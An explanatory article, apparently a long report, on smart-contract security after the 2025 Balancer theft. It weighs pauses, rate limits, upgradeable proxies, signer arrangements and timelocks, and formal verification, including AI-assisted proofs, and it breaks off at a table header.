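Nobody could freeze the v5 pools, and the attackers emptied one after another on several blockchains. PeckShield put the total at $128.64 million. Balancer's final total was $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Of that sum, Balancer and others protected or recovered $45.7 million, including $19.3 million that the pause kept in the v6 pools, and the attackers still held $75.4 million. Balancer's total therefore seems to include the $19.3 million that was never taken, which would put the amount taken at about $102 million.

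Once the v6 pools were frozen, large depositors such as Crypto.com and Ether.fi withdrew safely. This is close to a natural experiment, since the two groups of pools shared a flaw and came under attack on the same morning. The comparison is imperfect because the thief chose which pools to rob first and might have left the v6 pools alone. But copycats would probably have found them. The thief's helper contract was public and easy to adapt, 27 projects had copied Balancer's v2 code, and copycat thefts continued a week later.

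The result is weaker evidence of what a pause would have saved in the v5 pools. The freeze came about 20 minutes after the first alert. Ethereum added roughly 100 blocks in that time, and a thief needs only one or two to empty a pool. A longer pause window would therefore not have saved the v5 pools that thieves robbed before anybody could react, although it would have stopped the copycats.

### What reviewers had seen in 2021

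Balancer had many reviews, and some came close to finding the error. According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, the audit firm examined a version in April 2021 that did not contain the error, but it found several similar rounding problems and wrote an appendix on how to manage them. In October 2021 it reviewed another kind of pool and reported a rounding problem that it now considers the same vulnerability. It rated the severity "undetermined" because it could not tell whether the problem was exploitable there, and it recommended thorough automated testing. When it reviewed the composable stable pools in September 2022, the mathematical library involved was out of scope.

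Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) traced the error for OpenZeppelin, which had audited v2 twice in 2021. The rounding rule was harmless in the pools the firm reviewed because they multiplied amounts by simple factors. An early note in the code warned that the rule was safe only if the factors did not change. Developers then changed them in new kinds of pool in July and September 2021 to account for exchange rates. Neither audit covered these pools, and later versions of the note omitted the warning.

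Both firms have reasons to stress the limits of their assignments, but the dates in the code support their accounts. Four firms reviewed parts of v2, and Certora mathematically proved some of its properties in 2022, but none about rounding. The reviewers worried less about rounding in 2021 than they would now. Trail of Bits says thefts of this kind became common only in 2023 and 2024. By then nobody could correct the existing pools, and the v6 pools that Balancer released in 2024 had the same error.

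### Halting a whole blockchain

Some of the blockchains that Balancer ran on could intervene themselves. Berachain's main exchange used Balancer's v2 code, and the network's validators, who run the computers that add its blocks, stopped the entire chain about two hours after the theft began. They then adopted a hard fork, a change to the rules that every validator's software must follow.

CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* says that a white hat running an automated trading program had already intercepted roughly $12 million and promised to return it. Berachain blocked that wallet from sending the money anywhere except its foundation's recovery address. The next day the foundation announced that it had recovered $12.8 million (Miller, 2025, *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit*). The halt and the fork held the money in place and stopped others from using the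 flaw, but the recovery also depended on an honest person reaching the money first.

A halt of this kind stops everyone's payments, including those of people who have never used the exchange. It also requires validators who are few enough, or closely enough connected, to agree within hours. Other networks tried narrower measures. Validators on Polygon refused to process the thief's transactions. Sonic froze the thief's accounts, but according to CertiK somebody got around the freeze and moved the $3.3 million. Ethereum, where the thief took about $91.5 million, did not halt.

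Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, wrote that some chains "went nuclear". The unease is reasonable, because validators who can freeze a thief's account can freeze anyone's. The same objection applies to StakeWise, which made the largest single recovery. The v5 pools had no administrator, but some of the tokens in them did, including the ones StakeWise issues to represent staked ether. StakeWise used its power over those tokens to take back about $20.9 million worth from the thief.

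### Rate limits and deposit caps

A rate limit restricts how much money can leave a contract in a given period. Trail of Bits recommends rate limits, along with pauses and timelocks, as secondary controls that reduce the damage from unforeseen kinds of attack. A contract can enforce the limit without an administrator, so even code that nobody controls can have one.

A hypothetical pool holds $10 million and allows at most $1 million in withdrawals an hour. If someone pauses the pool 20 minutes into a theft, the loss is at most $1 million. If nobody can pause it, the thief can take everything in ten hours. Depositors can leave during those hours, but their withdrawals count toward the same hourly limit, so they have to compete with the thief.

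A limit of 10% an hour would have helped Truebit a great deal, because its team responded about two hours after the alarm and could still change the contract. By then the thief could have taken no more than about 30% of the ether. Nobody could stop Aztec Connect's contract, so the limit would only have drawn out the theft. A few depositors might have noticed in time and withdrawn, but the delay would not have helped those who had forgotten their deposits or lost their keys.

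Limits also get in the way of honest users. Within half an hour of the Balancer theft, one depositor who had been inactive for three years withdrew $6.5 million in a single transaction, according to Bankless. A strict limit would have blocked that withdrawal just when the depositor most wanted it. On an exchange, such a limit would block large trades every day.

A deposit cap limits how much a contract can hold, and therefore how much can be stolen from it. It would do little to deter thieves, since even small contracts can be worth searching for flaws. The table applies a hypothetical cap of 2,000 ether to the pools that the thief drained on Ethereum, using Rekt's figures, which count each staked-ether token as one ether.

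| Pool | Taken (ether) | Most a thief could take with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 11,474 | 2,000 |
| Second | 6,222 | 2,000 |
| Third | 2,559 | 2,000 |
| Fourth | 2,083 | 2,000 |
| Three smallest, together | 2,395 | 2,395 |
| Total | 24,733 | 10,395 |

The cap would have cut the loss by 58%, mostly by shrinking the two largest pools. This estimate assumes that depositors turned away from a full pool would have kept their money out of Balancer. Some would probably have put it in another pool with the same error, and a cap on each pool does not limit the total across pools that share the code. A cap on the whole system would limit the total, but it would also stop the exchange from growing.

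### Retiring a contract and moving the money out

A contract that holds nothing cannot lose anything, so its owners could set a date in advance for closing it and returning the deposits. But it is easy to close a contract to new business and leave the deposits in place. In 2024 Balancer's members planned to block the creation of new v5 pools from about the end of June, because those pools would have no pause window. The existing pools kept their deposits, and thieves drained many of them 16 months later. Aztec Connect also gave its users notice to leave, but it still held money when a thief attacked it.

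After the theft, Balancer blocked new v2 pools on every network. In January 2026 its voters also approved a plan to allow only withdrawals on two smaller blockchains, Fraxtal and Mode (Alea Research, 2026).

Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, describe how Balancer, working with Certora, also emptied several older pools on its users' behalf. The pools were at risk but had not yet been robbed. The rescuers moved out $4.1 million, about nine days after the theft, judging by the block numbers. Outside white hats separately returned about $3.9 million under the Security Alliance's safe harbor agreement, which Balancer had adopted before the theft. Three rescuers on the Arbitrum network returned small sums and gave up their rewards by not identifying themselves.

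Returning the money to its owners took more work than moving it. Many depositors held their pool shares through other services, such as Aura and Beefy, so volunteers had to trace deposits through those contracts to work out how much each person was owed. Balancer planned to give owners 180 days to claim their money. One depositor objected that it should simply send the money back, since nobody should lose their funds for being offline for six months. A supporter of the plan replied that the pools were so old that many owners would probably never claim.

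Developers could write a closing date into a contract before release, after which it would stop trading and allow only withdrawals. Everybody would know the date, and closing the contract would not require a key. An early enough date would have shut the v5 pools before the theft, and anyone who remembered the pools could still have withdrawn their funds. But healthy contracts would also have to close, and their users would have to move to successors whose code is newer and less tested.

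### Where a pause falls short

The Balancer pause worked partly because the error was in trading. Depositors in a paused pool can still withdraw a proportional share of whatever it holds, which does not require the faulty calculation. The Aztec Connect thief withdrew false deposits, so a pause would have had to freeze withdrawals, including those of honest users. If nobody can patch the contract, lifting that pause brings the flaw back, and keeping it forever deprives users of their deposits as surely as a theft would. A pause can therefore replace a patch only if users can still withdraw through code the flaw does not affect.

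Setting a fixed limit on the length of a pause and keeping withdrawals open address much of the fear that a pause will trap people's money. Balancer still keeps its promise of open withdrawals in version 3, whose core allows recovery withdrawals even when everything else is frozen, according to its *Vault Constants (defined in code)*. Lido's committee can freeze a service for at most 21 days without going back to the voters.

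The power to pause can still be abused. Balancer's members warned in 2024 that outsiders might pressure its voters or key holders to pause the pools and then cancel everyone else's right to reopen them. A court or government could apply the same pressure. A project with a pause key may also find it harder to escape sanctions with the argument that worked for Tornado Cash's contracts. But losing a pause key is much less dangerous than losing a key that can replace the code, because a thief with only the pause key could close the exchange but could not take deposits.

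Automatic pausing adds false alarms. In January 2026 Balancer's voters unanimously let Hypernative pause version 3 as well, including its entire core on each network in the worst case. The new module also reacts when the exchange rates that some pools rely on move too far, so an attacker who could distort one of those rates might shut down the pools without stealing anything. A mistaken pause would evidently interrupt trades that earn fees, which Hypernative planned to avoid in its live test by choosing a kind of pool that nobody was using on the network chosen for the test.

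Speed is the hardest problem. Nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench used a single transaction, and software that reacts to a completed transaction can't save the money already taken. The pause helped in the Balancer case because the thief attacked many pools over about an hour. When a thief robs a single contract, the defender has time to act only if the preparations are visible. Blockaid's six minutes of warning before the Aztec Connect theft would have been enough for an automatic pause but probably not for a committee. If the thief prepares and steals in the same transaction, only a rule already in the contract, such as a rate limit, would reduce the loss.

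Pausing is more useful against flaws that a defender finds first, if the contract has a safe way to withdraw money. Someone must also keep the power to pause for as long as the contract holds money. Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it was closing, and its co-founder cited legal exposure from the theft, according to The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026). The exchange continues without the company, and a small emergency group that Balancer's voters authorized can still pause it.

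### A stop mechanism in European law

The European Union requires some smart contracts to include a way to stop them. Article 36 of its Data Act covers people who sell applications that use smart contracts to carry out data-sharing agreements, or who deploy such contracts for others. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must provide for safe termination or interruption, control access to the contract, keep records of its code and transactions, and make sure it matches the agreement. A developer would need to build in a way for such a contract to stop before giving up all control of it.

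The rule does not apply to exchanges like Balancer, because they do not carry out data-sharing agreements. It may also be repealed. The European Commission has proposed deleting these requirements as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several of the EU's digital laws. In July 2026 the member states' governments in the Council had a compromise text that was still open to negotiation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

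## Does making code upgradeable solve the problem or move it?

Pausing a flawed contract can stop it from operating, but repairing it requires new code. Developers who want to be able to repair a contract must give someone the power to replace its code. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people misuse or lose that power, and on how often it reduces the harm from a flaw.

### How a proxy works

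Nobody can edit a contract's bytecode, so an upgradeable system uses two contracts. The proxy has the address users know and holds their money and ownership records. The other contract, the implementation, contains the rules.

Suppose a developer builds a simple savings contract this way. The developer puts the implementation on the blockchain, then the proxy, and records the addresses of the implementation and an admin in the proxy. When a depositor requests a withdrawal from the proxy, the proxy looks up the implementation and applies its withdrawal rule to the proxy's own balances. If the rule is wrong, the developer deploys a corrected implementation and the admin changes the address in the proxy. The next withdrawal follows the new rule, and depositors don't have to move their money.

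The admin could just as easily point the proxy to code that pays the admin everything. Many proxies can also share one implementation, so a developer can repair thousands of contracts at once, but one mistake can harm them all. In 2017 someone took control of the shared code behind a group of Parity wallets because its set-up was incomplete, then destroyed it. This permanently locked up about $155 million.

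### What goes wrong in upgrades

The Parity case is one of 37 incidents that Wang, He and colleagues collected from four public databases for *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025). They also searched the records of Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain up to 2023 and found that only 83,085 of 830,387 upgradeable contracts (10%) had ever changed the code they run. Many of these went through the same versions in the same order, so there were only 20,902 distinct sequences of versions.

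Upgrades are also hard for depositors to see. Only 30% of the upgraded contracts followed the standard proxy designs, and the main blockchain explorers failed to recognize 64,273 of them (77%). In 319 cases an explorer displayed code that the contract was not running.

The 37 incidents involved more than $400 million, including money that was frozen for a time and not stolen. They fall into four groups:

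| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete set-up | 4 | Parity, about $155 million locked |
| Clash between versions, or between proxy and implementation | 7 | Aave, about $110 million frozen for a week |
| Flaw in the new version | 12 | SafeMoon, about $8 million |
| Malicious new version | 14 | Radiant, about $58 million |

Wang and colleagues divide the groups into eight types of risk, one of which has not yet caused a known incident. Clashes occur only with upgrades. One version of EFVault's code stored a very large deposit limit in a location that the next version read as a multiplier for valuing deposits. The new version therefore paid out far too much and lost about $5.1 million. An upgrade at Aave removed a function that other contracts relied on. Such a removal can permanently disable a dependent contract that cannot itself be patched.

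The 12 flawed versions support the warning that a patch is new code and can have flaws of its own. SafeMoon's developers wrote a check backwards, so everyone except the authorized people could create tokens. AI agents may not remove this risk soon, because they have so far been worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them.

Wang and colleagues also scanned upgraded contracts for similar problems and counted 31,407 issues, a total that overstates the danger. In 19,619 cases the contract left the standard place for its admin's address empty, often because its developers used the owner's account for upgrades. Another 7,061 upgrades added powers such as moving the contract's assets or blocking particular users, which can have legitimate purposes. Only 187 contracts left a gap between deployment and set-up in which a stranger could have taken control.

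### One key, several signers or a vote

Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) ranks arrangements for controlling a contract by how much damage a thief could do. The weakest arrangement gives one key every power. If its holder might need it in an emergency, the key may have to be kept on an internet-connected computer. Theft of such keys caused most of the malicious upgrades that Wang and colleagues studied. At Wilder World, a thief who controlled one governing contract replaced the code of eight others. Key holders can also steal from their own projects. Wang and colleagues classed the loss of about $32 million at Meerkat Finance as a "rug pull", in which a project's own team takes the money.

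A multisig spreads the power over several people, which helps only if an attacker must win over enough of them. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of tricking each signer, and each signer has a 70% chance of answering an emergency call within an hour, all independently:

| Signatures needed | Attacker gets enough | Enough signers answer in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 97% |
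| 3 of 5 | 6% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 53% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 88% |

With these numbers, two signatures out of five are easier to obtain than one key, because the attacker has five people to try. Requiring two of five is safer only if the chance of tricking each signer is below about 13%. A larger group can be better on both counts. But signers are rarely independent, since one convincing campaign may reach all of them. In the Radiant theft, the attackers obtained enough keys to defeat the multisig.

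Trail of Bits also recommends dividing the powers, so that a large group of signers controls only upgrades while smaller groups handle daily settings, pauses and the cancellation of suspicious changes. This division adds complexity, which creates new chances for mistakes.

If a project's token holders vote on upgrades, there is no single key to steal, but anyone who gathers enough tokens can pass a malicious upgrade. Attackers used votes to take about $16 million from Curio and about $1 million from Atlantis Loans. The theft at Atlantis Loans was not limited to deposits, because the new code also took tokens from the wallets of users who had given the contract permission to move them. An attack costs less when the attacker can borrow tokens instead of buying them, and Futureswap's attacker won a vote with borrowed tokens.

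### Stolen keys and flawed code compared

Stolen keys have cost far more than flawed code in recent years. Chainalysis, a tracing company cited by Trail of Bits, attributed 43.8% of the money taken in hacks in 2024 to stolen keys, five times the share of any other verified method. For 2025, Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* attributed 53% of losses ($2.12 billion) to access control failures and 12.8% ($512 million) to contract flaws.

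These shares are little evidence about upgradeability, because most of the stolen money was never in an upgradeable contract. The largest thefts of 2025 were from centralized exchanges, which hold customers' money in wallets and need keys to pay it out. The money taken in the wallet breaches that caused most of the losses in November 2026 wasn't in upgradeable contracts either.

Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* (2026) breaks down losses by cause. Thieves took about $764 million in 67 incidents from April to June, 88.3% of it through compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. The middle rows of the table divide that share by how the thieves got in.

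| Route | Incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in contracts | 44 | $87.7 million |
| False data fed to an outside verifier (KelpDAO) | 1 | $292 million |
| Administrative control over settings (Drift) | 1 | $285 million |
| Stolen key used to install malicious code (Wasabi) | 1 | $5 million |
| Other keys, signers and infrastructure | 18 | $92.9 million |

Wasabi is the only malicious upgrade among the operational thefts that Hacken lists individually, and it accounts for less than 1% of the quarter's losses. Without KelpDAO and Drift, operational failures cost about $98 million, only slightly more than flawed code. The boundary between the two categories is also uncertain, since Hacken counts the TrustedVolumes theft as an operational failure even though the cause was a check missing from its contract.

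The quarter was unusual because two thefts dominated it. But Unchained (2026) reports that Blockaid found a similar pattern in the first half of the year, attributing 74% of stolen funds to operational failures. Hacken counted $1.18 billion in losses in the third quarter and named compromised keys, supply-chain attacks and contract flaws as the main causes.

Losses from malicious upgrades also look small over a longer period. The 14 cases that Wang and colleagues found between 2021 and 2024 cost about $115 million, not much more than contract flaws cost in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Their collection probably misses some small cases, and the comparison leaves out the thefts that upgrades prevented, which nobody can count.

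### Was upgrade power to blame for Drift and KelpDAO?

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain that also offers loans. The thief who robbed it on April 1, 2026, used administrative power, but published accounts describe no code upgrade. The company described "a rapid takeover of Drift's Security Council administrative powers" (quoted in Garcia, 2026). Any two of the council's five members could act for it, with no waiting period.

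According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the thief tricked two members of Drift's council into approving harmful transactions in advance. Such approvals normally expire within minutes, but a Solana feature meant for offline signing kept these valid indefinitely. When Drift changed the council's membership in late March, the earlier approvals became useless, but the thief had new ones within days. Sources disagree on whether the thief also had the members' keys. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) refers to compromised admin keys, whereas BlockSec concluded that the keys were safe.

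With control of the settings, the thief made the system accept a worthless token as security for loans and emptied the system in about 12 minutes. Drift had withdrawal limits that would have slowed the theft, but the thief used the administrator's powers to relax them. Such limits protect against a captured administrator only if the administrator can't change them. By Drift's own timeline, it paused trading and borrowing almost two and a half hours after the takeover.

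Drift (2026) put the loss at $295 million. Freezing the code would not have prevented the theft, because the thief did not alter it. To prevent it, Drift would also have had to give up control of its settings, and it could then no longer have listed new currencies or adjusted the risk of loans.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, and uses the messaging system LayerZero to move it between blockchains. An independent verifier must confirm that a transfer happened on one chain before the other releases the tokens. On April 18, attackers who had broken into LayerZero Labs' servers fed false data to its verifier, which confirmed a transfer that never happened. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) found that the contract releasing the tokens worked exactly as designed.

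KelpDAO's $292 million loss was not a direct result of upgradeability, since the attackers used neither an upgrade nor an admin key. But the power to change settings played a part. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) says the bridge's owner had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. If nobody could have changed that setting, the attackers would have had to deceive a second verifier as well.

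LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) initially blamed Kelp for ignoring LayerZero's advice to use several verifiers. OpenZeppelin pointed out that single-verifier setups were common and appeared in default reference materials. Three weeks after the theft, LayerZero admitted that it should not have let its own verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026).

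### The timelock dilemma

BlockSec argues that a delay would have given Drift's team a chance to stop the takeover. A timelock is a contract that creates this delay by publishing each approved change and blocking it for a set period, so depositors can withdraw their money and a guardian can cancel the change. This only helps if somebody is watching, and Trail of Bits blames a preventable theft from Beanstalk on a one-day timelock that nobody monitored.

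A timelock also makes an urgent repair public before it takes effect, because the corrected implementation is on the blockchain while the flawed one still holds the money. An attacker can compare the two and find the flaw by studying a few changed lines instead of a whole system. The Zcash developers avoided this problem by stopping the Orchard pool with an update that did not reveal why.

A hypothetical contract holding $100 million illustrates the tradeoff in delaying upgrades. Each year there is a 2% chance that a thief gains control of upgrades and a 5% chance that the developers must repair a serious flaw. Without a delay, the thief takes everything, but a repair takes effect before anyone can study it. With a delay, guardians block 80% of malicious upgrades, but announcing a repair reveals the flaw, and attackers exploit 30% of these flaws before the repair takes effect.

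| Arrangement | Yearly loss from captured power | Yearly loss from announced repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Delay | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Delay, attackers exploit 60% of announced flaws | $0.4 million | $3 million | $3.4 million |
| Delay, with a pause that cuts this to 5% | $0.4 million | $0.25 million | $0.65 million |

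The delay's benefits barely outweigh its harms at first, and the harms become greater if AI doubles attackers' success with announced flaws. Adding the ability to pause the code makes the delay worthwhile again. Trail of Bits accordingly puts a long delay on upgrades but none on pauses. This combination is weakest when the flaw is in the withdrawal rules, because the pause then stops depositors from withdrawing during the delay, which was meant to let them leave.

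### Keeping some of the power

Some projects let an emergency council skip the delay. Arbitrum's Security Council used this power to rewrite a core contract and freeze $71 million. The amount matches what Hacken lists as frozen after the KelpDAO theft, so the council apparently limited a loss that began in another project's system. But a council that can act at once is also a prime target for thieves, as Drift's was. It needs enough members that winning over a few would not give an attacker control, and enough who will respond at any hour.

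Other projects start upgradeable and freeze later, once the code has had some years of use. Tornado Cash did this in 2020. Freezing ends the danger of a stolen upgrade key, but the last upgrade hasn't had the same years of use, and Aztec Connect froze immediately after an upgrade that no outside auditor had reviewed. Stopping changes well before giving up the key would be safer.

A project can also freeze its core and leave the parts around it replaceable. No one, including LayerZero Labs, can upgrade or pause LayerZero's central contract, which applications call to send messages. The company can add new versions of the library that checks messages but can't alter or remove old ones, and each application chooses its own library settings and verifiers. An application therefore doesn't have to trust LayerZero Labs not to change the rules, but it can still choose unsafe settings or verifiers.

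Under that design, the fixed contracts enforce whatever the application has chosen, so LayerZero could not ban single-verifier arrangements after the KelpDAO theft. Instead, LayerZero Labs stopped signing as anyone's only verifier and said it would raise the default to at least three verifiers. An application can still rely on a single verifier run by another company.

An upgrade can also change the blockchain's own rules, as Zcash's did to repair Orchard. Miners and exchanges choose whether to install such a change, so no small group can impose a malicious one. Operators may accept the effort and disruption to fix a function everyone depends on, but they are unlikely to do so for each of the thousands of contracts on the chain. Berachain's fork after the Balancer theft was an exception.

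### The case for giving up the power entirely

Liquity chose to have no administrator who could change its lending contracts, so users don't have to trust one. Trail of Bits ranks immutability above every arrangement of signers and delays for approving upgrades, and names Liquity and Uniswap as two of the best examples. When a contract has no upgrade key, no thief, dishonest founder or bought vote can use one to change it. Both projects still keep a narrow power to distribute fees or incentives.

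LayerZero makes a related argument for its fixed core. After the KelpDAO theft, it said that a single system with shared security could have spread the damage to every application, whereas only one was affected. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its review of the other applications found no further thefts.

The drawback is that a design without an administrator has to be right the first time, and Liquity V2 was not. Trail of Bits says the contracts must be simple, concise and extremely well tested, and the whole lending system changes as a result. Developers cannot add a new currency to an existing market, so they deploy a separate market for it, with risk settings that are fixed forever or follow a formula. Users decide which market to trust.

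Even simple and well-reviewed code can depend on something that fails later. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that Ethereum Foundation researchers have warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used in Tornado Cash's zero-knowledge proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". Justin Drake of the foundation saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash's pools with one forged proof. A review of the contracts in 2020 could have found no mistake, because the weakness is in the mathematics they rely on.

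Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time of the warning, and nobody can replace its curve. The foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing. The developers of an upgradeable mixer might have been able to switch it to another curve, but a mixer that somebody controls is also easier to sanction.

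## Can formal verification make code safe enough never to need a patch?

A contract that nobody can change has to be right before release, but tests, audits and AI agents can all miss flaws. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do or must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A computer checks every step of the proof. An audit gives less assurance as attackers' tools improve, but no tool can break a proved property unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Code that cannot be patched therefore has the most to gain from a proof, provided that the specification forbids the losses that matter.

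### Testing some cases and proving all of them

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the developer expected. A fuzzer generates test inputs automatically and covers far more cases, but still only a sample. With testing, "you cover a lot of cases and hope that's good enough", as Cuellar put it in *Formal Verso*, an article from Galois, a company that offers formal verification. Ethereum contracts usually store amounts as 256-bit numbers, so a function that takes a single amount has about 10^77 possible inputs. A computer running a billion tests a second for a century would try about 3 × 10^18 of them.

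A proof covers every input by reasoning about an unspecified amount x, as algebra does. With an automatic prover, people write the properties and the software tries to prove each one or find a case that breaks it. The audit firm Certora sells the best-known prover for contracts. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that Certora's prover follows loops only up to a fixed number of rounds. With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI model writes the proof and the program checks it. This takes more work but can handle loops of any length.

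### A vault, worked through

Suppose a vault keeps a table of how much each person may withdraw. The deposit function increases the caller's entry by the amount paid. The withdrawal function checks that the caller's entry is at least as large as the request, subtracts the amount and pays it out. Total withdrawals must never exceed total deposits.

Let P be everything that people have ever paid in, W everything they have ever withdrawn, and S the sum of the entries in the table. The property to prove is that W never exceeds P. It is easiest to prove by way of a more detailed statement that should hold after every call:

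S = P − W

The proof checks the starting point and then everything that can happen next:

- At the start all three totals are zero, so the statement holds.
- A deposit of x raises P by x and one entry by x, so both sides rise by x.
- A withdrawal of x raises W by x and lowers one entry by x, so both sides fall by x.
- A call that the contract rejects changes nothing.

The vault has no other functions, so the statement holds after any number of calls, in any order and for any amounts. No entry can be negative, so S can't be either, and W can never exceed P.

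Each step of the proof depends on what the code does. If the developer forgot the check in the withdrawal function, someone with an entry of 1 could ask for 5. The entry can't be negative, so in older code it would wrap around to an enormous number instead of becoming −4. It would not have fallen by x, so the withdrawal step would be false and the computer would reject the proof. An unchecked addition like the one in Truebit's price formula could break the deposit step in the same way.

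Real proofs use statements of this kind. In *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues teach the rule that the sum of deposits never exceeds the contract's balance. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved that a token contract's total supply always equals the sum of all balances.

### Losses that the property allows

Suppose the withdrawal function lets callers choose whose entry to draw on without checking that it is theirs. Alice deposits 100, and a thief withdraws 100 from her entry. P is 100, W is 100 and S is 0, so the statement still holds. The computer would accept the proof even though the thief has taken Alice's deposit.

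The developers could add a rule that nobody may withdraw more than they deposited. That would expose this flaw but not a withdrawal function that rejects every call, because a vault that never pays anyone obeys both rules. Both are safety properties, which forbid bad events. Ruling out a frozen vault takes a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, such as a depositor being able to withdraw. Liveness matters a great deal in unpatchable code, where funds can be locked permanently, as happened with the Parity wallets.

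### What Certora had proved about Balancer

Balancer, the exchange that thieves robbed in November 2025, had a gap of this kind. Its list of audits shows that Certora reviewed the central vault in April 2021 and the composable stable pools, the kind that the thieves robbed, in September 2022. Certora reported in *Stable Pool* (2022) that it had found bugs in the pools during the review and had proved the code "correct with respect to the formal rules".

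Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the two main properties behind that result. The shares that users hold in a pool never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Like the vault's rule, these properties stop people from creating unbacked claims. Neither limits how trades can change the value of existing shares, and thieves used the rounding error to extract value through trades.

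With hindsight, Certora named two properties that would have caught the error. Swapping one currency for another and back should never leave traders with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. Neither needs advanced mathematics, and the firm says it routinely proves similar rules for other projects.

Even if Certora had checked the right property, it might have missed the error. To make the proofs manageable, it replaced the pools' mathematical functions with simplified ones, and it acknowledges that this can mask small rounding errors that build up. The difficulty remains in Balancer's version 3, where Certora proved the swap-and-return rule only for simplified pools, with tests covering the rest, because the real calculations were too complex for its prover.

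### Other ways a proof can fall short

A specification can also be wrong. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined libcrux and a related cryptographic library, whose makers had advertised formal verification, and described 13 flaws that verification had missed. Nine were in code that the makers had not verified, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that parts of the library remain unverified and that users must also trust the proof software and the compilers.

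A proof also relies on assumptions about things outside the code. A lending contract may use prices supplied by another contract, and a proof that it applies its lending rules correctly still holds if those prices are false. A proof that KelpDAO's contract released tokens only after a verifier's confirmation would have held throughout that theft, because the contract did receive a confirmation, though a false one. Cryptographic assumptions can fail too, and researchers have warned about the elliptic curve used in Tornado Cash's zero-knowledge proofs.

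Compilers introduce errors of their own. If someone proves a property of the source code, the bytecode may still behave differently. While preparing proofs, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou ran into a known bug in the Solidity compiler that could leave old data behind when a contract replaced a stored list. Even a verified compiler can be wrong. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, recalls that researchers found faulty output in 2011 from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The proof's description of the processor had left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. (Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum.)

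The same danger applies to the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the software that runs contracts, because a proof about bytecode needs a mathematical model of the EVM. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used a model that had passed all the official tests for its version of Ethereum, but it wrongly returned empty data for memory reads of 264 bytes or more. They could not complete two of their proofs until they corrected the model. This error blocked proofs of true statements, but a different error could allow a proof of a false one.

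### How much work a proof used to take

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is the standard example of how much work proof used to take. In 2009, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code matched an abstract description of how it should behave. The proof rules out crashes and unsafe operations if the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. According to its makers, Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which they verified 7,500, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

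Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributes 20 of those years to the proof, or half a working day for every line of the kernel. He argues that bugs cost most developers less than proofs would, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. That argument doesn't apply to a contract that holds millions and can't be fixed.

Proofs also need maintenance when code changes. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of new proof work, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Frozen code avoids this work because its proof never goes out of date. Frozen code also tends to be short, which should make it easier to verify. The EVM limits a contract to about 24 kilobytes of bytecode, and the same paper cites evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

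AI has sharply reduced the labor needed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line operating system kernel that students use in coursework. It took 102 days, including building the framework. Even if both researchers had worked on it every day, that would be a little over half a person-year. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code compared with 23 for seL4, but nobody has to read them because a computer checks the proof.

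The comparison with seL4 is loose, since the two teams proved different things. The xv6 proof covers the boot code and starts from the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. But it does not show that programs always make progress, or that one program can't learn another's data. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one in the official model of the processor. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

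### Proofs of real contracts by AI agents

The most direct evidence on contracts comes from EquiVM, the framework that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built in Lean. An AI agent first writes a specification that describes, in a readable language, what the contract's bytecode does. It then proves that the bytecode behaves as the specification describes for every call. Agents completed this for all 35 contracts that the researchers tried, without changing their source code. The researchers measured nine large ones in detail, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These five are typical:

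| Contract | Purpose | Source lines | Proof lines | Proof time | Human prompts | Matches the deployed code? |
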